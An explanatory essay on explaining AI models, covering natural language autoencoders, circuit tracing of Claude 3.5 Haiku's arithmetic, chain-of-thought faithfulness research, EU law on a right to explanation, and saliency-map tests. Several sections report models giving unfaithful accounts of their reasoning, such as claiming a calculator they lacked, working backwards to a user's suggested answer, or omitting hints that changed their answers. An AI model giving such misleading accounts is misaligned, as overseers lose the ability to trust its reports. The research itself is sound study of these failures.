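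Even if neurons are readable, there may be too many to read. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in the parts of Qwen they tested, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

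### Translating activity into text

Some recent tools train a language model to describe the activity in ordinary sentences instead of dividing it into parts. *LatentQA*, presented in 2026, trains a model to answer questions about another model's activity. The training requires examples with known answers, so researchers have to guess beforehand what the activity contains.

Natural language autoencoders avoid this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. One copy of the model receives the activity h at a single point in a text and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second copy receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers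 measure by

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activity. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic says it judges the description indirectly because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so nobody can check the description directly. But a good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The second copy starts out as the first layers of the model under study, so it should produce much the same activity if it is given the original input. A description that repeated the input could therefore score very well without revealing anything about how the model had interpreted it.

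The text could also mislead if the two copies had developed a private code, in which words lost their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since the score fell only slightly when they paraphrased the text, shuffled its points or translated it into French. False statements are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the tool named a source that the passage did not mention. These errors stayed about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several points in the passage.

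These checks work only for statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the passage. The tool is most useful for finding things a model does not write down, such as signs that it has recognised a situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe this recognition directly, so they changed the situation in ways that should make it more or less likely. When they made test scenarios more realistic, for example, the descriptions mentioned testing less often.

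The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify causes of the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", had the second copy turn both versions into activity, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activity. About half the time, the model then ended its line with something that fitted the new version, such as "mouse". In a second experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a task that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The second result is more convincing because the edit did not contain the answer.

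Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, returns to the older idea of generating an input, training a language model to write passages that produce a given pattern of activity in another model. Anyone can check such a passage, unlike a description, by running the other model on it. The passages activated 89 per cent of the sparse autoencoder features held out for testing. But like the generated pictures of cats and cars, they show only what produces the activity, and a person still has to work out what the passages have in common.

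The tests compare the texts with quite different things:

| Text | What researchers compare it with | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron descriptions | The neuron's activity on each word | What makes the neuron active |
| Tigges and colleagues' descriptions, used to replace a neuron's activity | The model's loss with the real activity | What makes the neuron active when it matters |
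| Natural language autoencoder | The activity, reconstructed from the text | That the text contains much of the information in the activity |
| Edited autoencoder text | The model's output after the edit | That what the text describes affects the output |
| Feng's generated passages | The activity they produce | What can produce this activity |

Anthropic used text of this kind when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team used to aim to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the past year, the team has focused more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision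 for Interpretability*.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading the models' output. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate incidents in which a model did something unwanted, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. The explanandum then shifts from the function of every component to the model's activity at one moment, or the action that followed it.

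A monitor that translates activity into text could be useful even if the text does not describe what caused an action, as long as certain phrases tend to appear when something is wrong. An investigation needs more than this correlation. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's text suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and found evidence for this in examples where somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

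## How a language model adds 36 and 59: internal computation and the model's own account

A language model can also describe in words how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation inside the model and found a different procedure. One path estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two together produced 95.

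The explanandum in both cases is the output Ŷ = 95. The explanans is either the internal computation that the researchers traced or the carrying that the model described.

### From a network to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the tracing method in *Circuit Tracing*. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each position. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the neurons' output using learned features. Replacing the language model's neurons with these features produces the replacement model, a kind of surrogate model.

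Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts what the neurons will put out from what they take in, so it can stand in for them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_m = D_1→m a_1 + D_2→m a_2 + … + D_m→m a_m

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_m approximates the output of the neurons at layer m. Training sets the numbers in E and D. JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero, and a training penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

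The features never reproduce the neurons' output exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the positions the model reads from, at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt only because of these two steps.

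With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature s on the input of another feature t is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (strength of s) × (connection weight from s to t)

The total input to t is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph draws the effects as arrows that run from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, and put the results in a table A. The influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is then

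B = A + A² + A³ + …

For example, if a token supplies half the input to a feature, and the feature supplies 40 per cent of the input to the output, that path has an influence of 0.2. Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the original nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers manually group those with similar roles.

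### Two paths to 95

Two-digit addition allowed the researchers to check the features' labels thoroughly. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. This exposed some of their mistakes. Based on ordinary text, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and not for other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8.

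In the graph for 36 + 59, features for the approximate size of the two numbers lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Separately, features for the final 6 and the final 9 lead to a feature for "6 + 9", which leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such entries. A feature that reads the two numbers directly receives an input of the form u(a) + v(b), one part from each number. Suppose it is active whenever this is above zero, and that it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

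[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] > 0,

and rearranging the same four terms gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0.

At least one of these brackets must be above zero, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither makes 5. So no feature can detect every sum of 5 in a single step. The model first has to detect particular pairs.

The same feature is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In one text, it helped the model predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the model had to add 36 and 59 again. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

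### How closely the graph matches the model

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features in Haiku itself. Reversing the features for the final 6 in 36 weakened the "6 + 9" and "ends in 5" features but left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the numbers' approximate size weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

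The answer 98 fits the model now adding 9 and 9, but reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The answer 98 also doesn't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 produces a 1 to carry too. The independence of the two paths is better evidence against carrying. In the school method, the tens digit depends on whether the ones produce a carry, so disabling the ones-digit path should disturb the estimate of the sum's size.

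Several measurements show how far the replacement can differ from the original:

- In Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller, 18-layer model it was about 11.5 per cent.
- Without error nodes or fixed attention, the replacement for the smaller model chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.
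- A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching it off.
- After a change to the features, the effects in the replacement and the original were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew substantially over further layers.

The checks on individual graphs are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

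Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of the failures occur because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. In one test, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

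### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Carrying the one is an algorithm people understand, but it is not a translation of what the model computed. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by four properties of its explanations:

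- **Model-level**: the explanation concerns the neural network, which turns a text into probabilities for the next token. It does not concern the larger system that picks a token, uses tools or combines several models.
- **Ontic**: it refers to things that really exist in the model. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" is not ontic, because there is no aether.
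- **Causal-mechanistic**: it follows a continuous chain of causes, step by step, from the beginning to the phenomenon. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps.
- **Falsifiable**: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

The addition graph is model-level and falsifiable. It is less clear whether the graph is ontic, because the "6 + 9" feature is part of the transcoder, not the original model. But changing the original model along the direction this feature represents alters its answers in roughly the predicted way, which suggests that something in the model corresponds to the feature. The graph is only partly causal-mechanistic, because the error nodes and fixed attention patterns leave gaps in the causal chain.

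Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. The carrying method is behaviourally faithful whenever the model adds correctly, but it is not explanatorily faithful if the graph is right.

One objection is that this assumes there is a single correct explanation for the steps to match, and there may not be one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with a case in which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues analysed the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid mechanistic explanations of the same model. The mechanisms were incompatible, and the four properties give no way to choose between them.

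Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that, other things being equal, researchers should prefer an explanation that is simple, predicts new observations and is hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. They also argue that it would be a miracle if an explanation correctly predicted a model's activity at layer after layer and still had the mechanism wrong. This argument helps less when two incompatible explanations both predict well. Researchers then need an intervention for which the two predict different results, as the carrying method and the two-path account do when researchers disable the computation of the ones digit.

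### Justifying an answer and explaining it

The model's account of carrying explains why 95 is the correct answer to 36 + 59 (Y), but not why the model gave that answer (Ŷ). The same account would justify the answer equally well if the model had output 95 at random.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its internal computations. If so, the model's sentence about carrying is a second explanandum, and its explanans is the training data D.

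The model wrote this sentence after it had answered, so the sentence cannot have caused the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model instead writes out steps before it answers. Every token it writes becomes part of the model inputs X_in for the next token, so a written step can affect everything that follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count reading this text as a system-level explanation, because the text comes from running the network many times. They suggest regarding such explanations as "epiphenomenal", or by-products with no effect on the outcome, because models often describe their own workings wrongly. That description fits the model's account of carrying, but it is too strong as a general claim about text written before an answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that many advanced abilities depend on chain-of-thought reasoning, which would be hard to explain if the written steps had no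 effect.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of written reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

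In the remaining example, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though it is about 0.76. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the reasoning led to the new number instead. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer.

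The written 0.8 may well have been a cause of the final 4, since five times 0.8 is 4. The text would still mislead a reader about why the model wrote 0.8.

### Counting how often models mention a hint

Tracing takes a lot of work, so most researchers test written reasoning by planting hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint added, such as a professor's suggestion that one option is right. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

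In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hints to questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, and checked whether models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily complete.

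Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that relied on the model's tendency to agree with someone, the methods barely agreed on which cases to count. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out many other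 things too.

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), looks at 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Only the reasoning acknowledged it in 94.7 per cent of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, compared with 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

Mentioning a hint is not the same as admitting to having followed it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore used a stricter measure. They gave 15 open-weight models, including some of the largest, questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should take in Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained information about the user's preferences. Among the answers that agreed with the user, they measured how many came with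 reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer:

rate = (answers that agree and whose reasoning states the decision) / (all answers that agree)

Every model had a higher rate when a summary stated the preference openly than when the model had to infer it from material such as emails. Every model also had a higher rate when the information came in the user's message than when it came from a software tool. This difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

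This experiment gives weaker evidence than the multiple-choice ones that the information caused the answer. Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers agreed with the user, and since each question had two sides, some would have agreed without the information. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the information. They also point out that their measure covers what is stated in the reasoning, not whether the reasoning affects the answer.

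### Changing the text or the activity

To test whether a written step is a cause of a model's answer, one can change the step and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 by writing 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adding the results to get 4,042. One can change 282 to 292 before the addition and let the model continue. If it now answers 4,052, the written number was a cause of the answer. If it still answers 4,042, it either computed the answer another way or corrected the mistake.

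In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models, cutting the written reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. As Young recounts, the effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task, so whether written reasoning explains an answer may depend on the problem as well as the model.

The same approach can separate two ways in which a hint may work. It may affect the answer directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. The following invented percentages show how often a model chooses the option that a hint suggests:

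| Hint in the question | Reasoning supplied to the model | Chooses the suggested option |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the hint | 20% |
| Yes | Written without the hint | 30% |
| No | Written with the hint | 65% |
| Yes | Written with the hint | 70% |

The hint raises the figure by 50 percentage points in total. It adds only 10 points if the reasoning stays the same, while the changed reasoning adds 45 points even without the hint. Most of the effect therefore comes from the change in the written reasoning, whether or not that reasoning mentions the hint.

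*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses measurements of direct and indirect effects to argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. In one example, the model reasoned as if an "electrical path" were a physical path that had to stay clear, which led it to the suggested answer. A reader could find the faulty step that led to the answer without learning what caused the fault. This is a fair objection to counting mentions of the hint if the explanandum is the answer. If the explanandum is the reasoning itself, the explanans should include the hint, which the text omits.

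*Thought Branches* (2025) uses resampling to study how this happens. The researchers stop the reasoning at various points and have the model write many new continuations from each. Comparing the answers from continuations that start just before and just after a sentence shows how much that sentence changed the probability of each answer. The method can show whether a hint causes one obviously bad step or slightly biases many steps.

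In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers insert a thought into a model's reasoning and then ask the model to account for its answer. The thought might be, for instance, that the model should leave Einstein out because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The researchers check whether Einstein is missing and whether the model discloses the reason. They know one cause of the omission because they wrote it themselves. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge it. Text written before an answer can therefore be a cause of that answer even when the model's later account is wrong.

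Changing the text cannot reveal causes that the text never contained, so researchers have to look for those in the model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of another language model that had read the whole text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translated the activity at each written token into words and trained a classifier to recognise from these words where reasoning becomes unfaithful.

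Both methods rely on associations. A probe can succeed by picking up information that the model contains but does not use. To show that the information is a cause, researchers must change the activity and check whether the reasoning or the answer changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed the features behind the 0.8.

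## A refused phone contract: what European law requires to be explained

When the law entitles people to an explanation, its wording determines the explanandum. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains such a right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), which arose from a dispute over a phone contract for €10 a month. The judgment refers to the customer as CK.

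An Austrian mobile operator refused CK a phone contract because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency because CK could not understand from this information how the agency had arrived at the score.

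The agency sent her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough, so CK took the city to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that the agency had to disclose at least:

- the data about CK that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
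- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because the score she had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of the score she had been sent would not have explained the result of that profiling.

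### What the court required

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

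The CJEU interpreted the two articles together and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain a result such as a credit profile. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used.

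The court requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible as well as accurate, so a complex formula alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The formula for the pneumonia score fully explains that score, but a patient given only the formula would probably not have a sufficient explanation by this standard.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that tells CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU neither used that term nor required this form.

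The words "actually applied" matter because of the two conflicting results. The court held that the agency must explain how it obtained the result of the actual profiling and that CK is entitled to see that profile if she has not received it.

If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state cannot fix the outcome of the weighing in advance. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* alerts companies to the duty to disclose the information to the authority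 or court. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as an automatic reason to refuse access need to be revised.

### How lawyers read the ruling

Lawyers summarise the main duty differently. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. The legal website Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the duty as an explanation of the procedure and principles "instead of disclosure of the algorithm". CK should get something close to the expert's list on the first reading, but a short account of the main factors and how they affected her score might be enough on the second.

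The judgment supports the second reading on formulas. The CJEU cited official guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. But "not necessarily" still allows a court to order disclosure of part of it. The CJEU neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list as a whole.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) reads the ruling broadly for a different reason. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) judges an explanation by whether people can use it to exercise their other rights. Both the judgment and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), offer support for this. The press release states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. This test is demanding because what someone needs to know depends on the challenge. CK would need to see her recorded address to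 find a mistake in it, but she would need to know how the agency used her sex or age to argue that it had discriminated against her.

The ruling gives less guidance on how to check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify that the agency based its assessment on the information it gave her. The CJEU replied that she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15, but it did not say that she must be able to check the explanation herself. An authority or court can check the explanation if given the confidential material.

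On 11 March, within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about it to the trade association for financial service providers. The circular was meant to make companies aware of the right to information about credit scoring.

### The score, the procedure or the refusal

Although the agency must "explain the procedure", the explanandum is better understood as CK's score, Ŷ. The CJEU described the right as covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. A leaflet about credit scoring in general would explain a procedure but nothing about CK. The explanantia are the data about her that the agency entered, X_in, and the principles by which it turned them into the score.

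If the agency tells CK how different data would have changed the result, the explanation is causal and runs from X_in to Ŷ. It does not show whether she would have failed to pay. The Vienna court also asked whether the agency must disclose where its parameters came from. In a trained model they come from the training data D, but the CJEU's answer does not specifically require disclosing that origin.

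This classification also affects the choice of method. Observational Shapley values could mislead CK about which of her data the agency had used. Interventional values would not, but she may still need a counterfactual explanation to find out what would have changed the result.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. CK can therefore have a right to an explanation from the agency, even though the operator turned her down, but explaining the score is still different from explaining the refusal.

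Suppose, with invented figures, that the average score is 64 out of 100. CK's address lowers hers by 9 points, her age lowers it by 5, and a long-standing bank account raises it by 2, which gives 52. If the score is a simple sum, this attribution is exactly right, and with an average address she would have scored 61. Whether she would then have got the contract depends on the operator:

| How the operator decides | Score of 52 | Score of 61 | What an explanation of the refusal must add |
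|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 55 | Refused | Accepted | The threshold of 55 |
| Software refuses everyone below 65 | Refused | Refused | The threshold of 65 |
| An employee reviews everyone below 55 and refuses CK because of an old unpaid bill | Refused | Accepted | The review and the bill |
| The operator refuses everyone with an unpaid bill, whatever their score | Refused | Refused | The rule about bills |

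The attribution is the same in every row. In the first row, it explains why CK got 52 and not 64, but she may be asking why the operator refused her a week after accepting her neighbour, who also got 52. If the operator raised the threshold from 50 to 55 in between, that change explains the difference, and nothing in CK's data does. In the last row, the score made no difference.

The CJEU gave a credit profile as its example of a "result". If CK learns only what would have changed her profile, she will not know whether the change would have been enough to get her the contract. The judgment records that the operator relied on the assessment, but not how it got from the assessment to the refusal.

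Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employee's involvement can also take a case outside it. If the employee in the third row really considers each case, CK could rely on Article 22 only by showing that the score itself counts as an automated decision, as it did in the SCHUFA case.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act makes the organisation's decision the explanandum. The Act imposes special rules on "high-risk" AI systems, many of them listed in its Annex III, and distinguishes the providers that develop a system from the deployers that use it professionally. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current wording. The right belongs to anyone affected by a deployer's decision if:

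- the deployer took the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person;
- the person considers that these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully what role the AI system played in the procedure, and "the main elements of the decision taken". So the explanantia can include a threshold, an employee's judgement or an unpaid bill, none of which is part of the model. In the example, a deployer that reported only the contributions of address, age and bank account would leave out the main element of the decision in the third row.

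*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for companies that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, discusses a situation almost identical to CK's. It confirms that Article 86 covers human decisions if the system's output was relevant and not merely subordinate. The third row would therefore qualify. A customer in the last row could not use the article to learn about the unpaid bill, because the score had nothing to do with the refusal.

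It is less clear whom CK would have to ask. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center thinks she could probably claim against the credit agency, because the agency uses the AI system and its score can count as a preliminary decision. But the agency may not know the operator's threshold or how its employees review applications. If the agency explained only its preliminary decision, CK would again get an explanation of the score.

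Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a leasing industry association, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk. It can still be unclear whether a particular scoring program is an AI system. The manual notes that AI systems are hard to separate from simple algorithms, and a program that gives a few facts equal weight might count as a simple algorithm. The GDPR right does not depend on this distinction, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

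Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right it grants. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR explanation does. The words "to the extent" also permit a narrower exclusion, in which the GDPR covers the score and Article 86 covers the parts of the decision that an explanation of the score leaves out.

BEUC also wants the court's account of "meaningful information" to apply to Article 86, and asks the EU for official guidelines. It argues that the explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. The explanans would then have to include how the company tested and supervised the system. This would make complaints easier, but it is a generous interpretation of "the main elements of the decision".

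### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Under the amendment, the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the obligations of the companies involved will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

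These postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable published by the Council of the EU (2026) does not postpone it. Going by the wording, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

A transitional rule removes much of the effect. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the Chapter III date only if their designs change significantly from that date onwards. That date is in December 2027, so the rule covers every high-risk system in use in December 2026. Read literally, it means that a private credit agency's existing system is not yet subject to Article 86, and may never be if the agency doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

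A court might limit this exception to rules about how companies build and run their systems, since Article 86 concerns what a person may ask after a decision. Until one does, a customer in CK's position has a safer claim under the GDPR. She should get an explanation of the score under it, but she may still have to ask the operator why 52 was not enough.

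## Whether a method explains what it is said to explain

When a heat map highlights the bird in a photograph to explain why a network answered "bird", the explanandum is the prediction Ŷ and the explanans is the set of highlighted pixels in X_in. Such a map can look like a good explanation even if it doesn't depend on the network, because simple software could also outline the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether heat maps change when the network does.

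### Heat maps of a scrambled network

Their first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first. At each step they compare the new heat map of a picture with the original. Their second test shuffles the labels in the training data. A network can memorise the wrong labels, but does no better than guessing on new pictures. In both tests, Ŷ loses its connection with what is in the picture, so an explanation of Ŷ should change.

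Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and of smaller networks for digits and clothes:

| Method | How it makes the map | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how a small change in each pixel would change the score | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Combines the activity patterns of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the score | Map changes |
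| Guided backpropagation | Works back through the layers like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way | Map stays almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | Map stays almost the same |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply each pixel's sensitivity by its brightness relative to a baseline | Signs change, but the outline of the object remains |

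The maps that stayed the same depended on the picture and the network's layout. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Adebayo and colleagues showed why with a single convolutional layer, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. In an even area such as a clear sky, pixels activate the layer in the same way and get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random.

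Multiplying by the input has a simpler effect. For example, if four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 5 and 8, multiplying them by the random gradients 2, −1, 1 and −1 gives 0, 0, 5 and −8, and multiplying them by the gradients −1, 3, −1 and 1 gives 0, 0, −5 and 8. A map that shows only the size of each value is identical for both.

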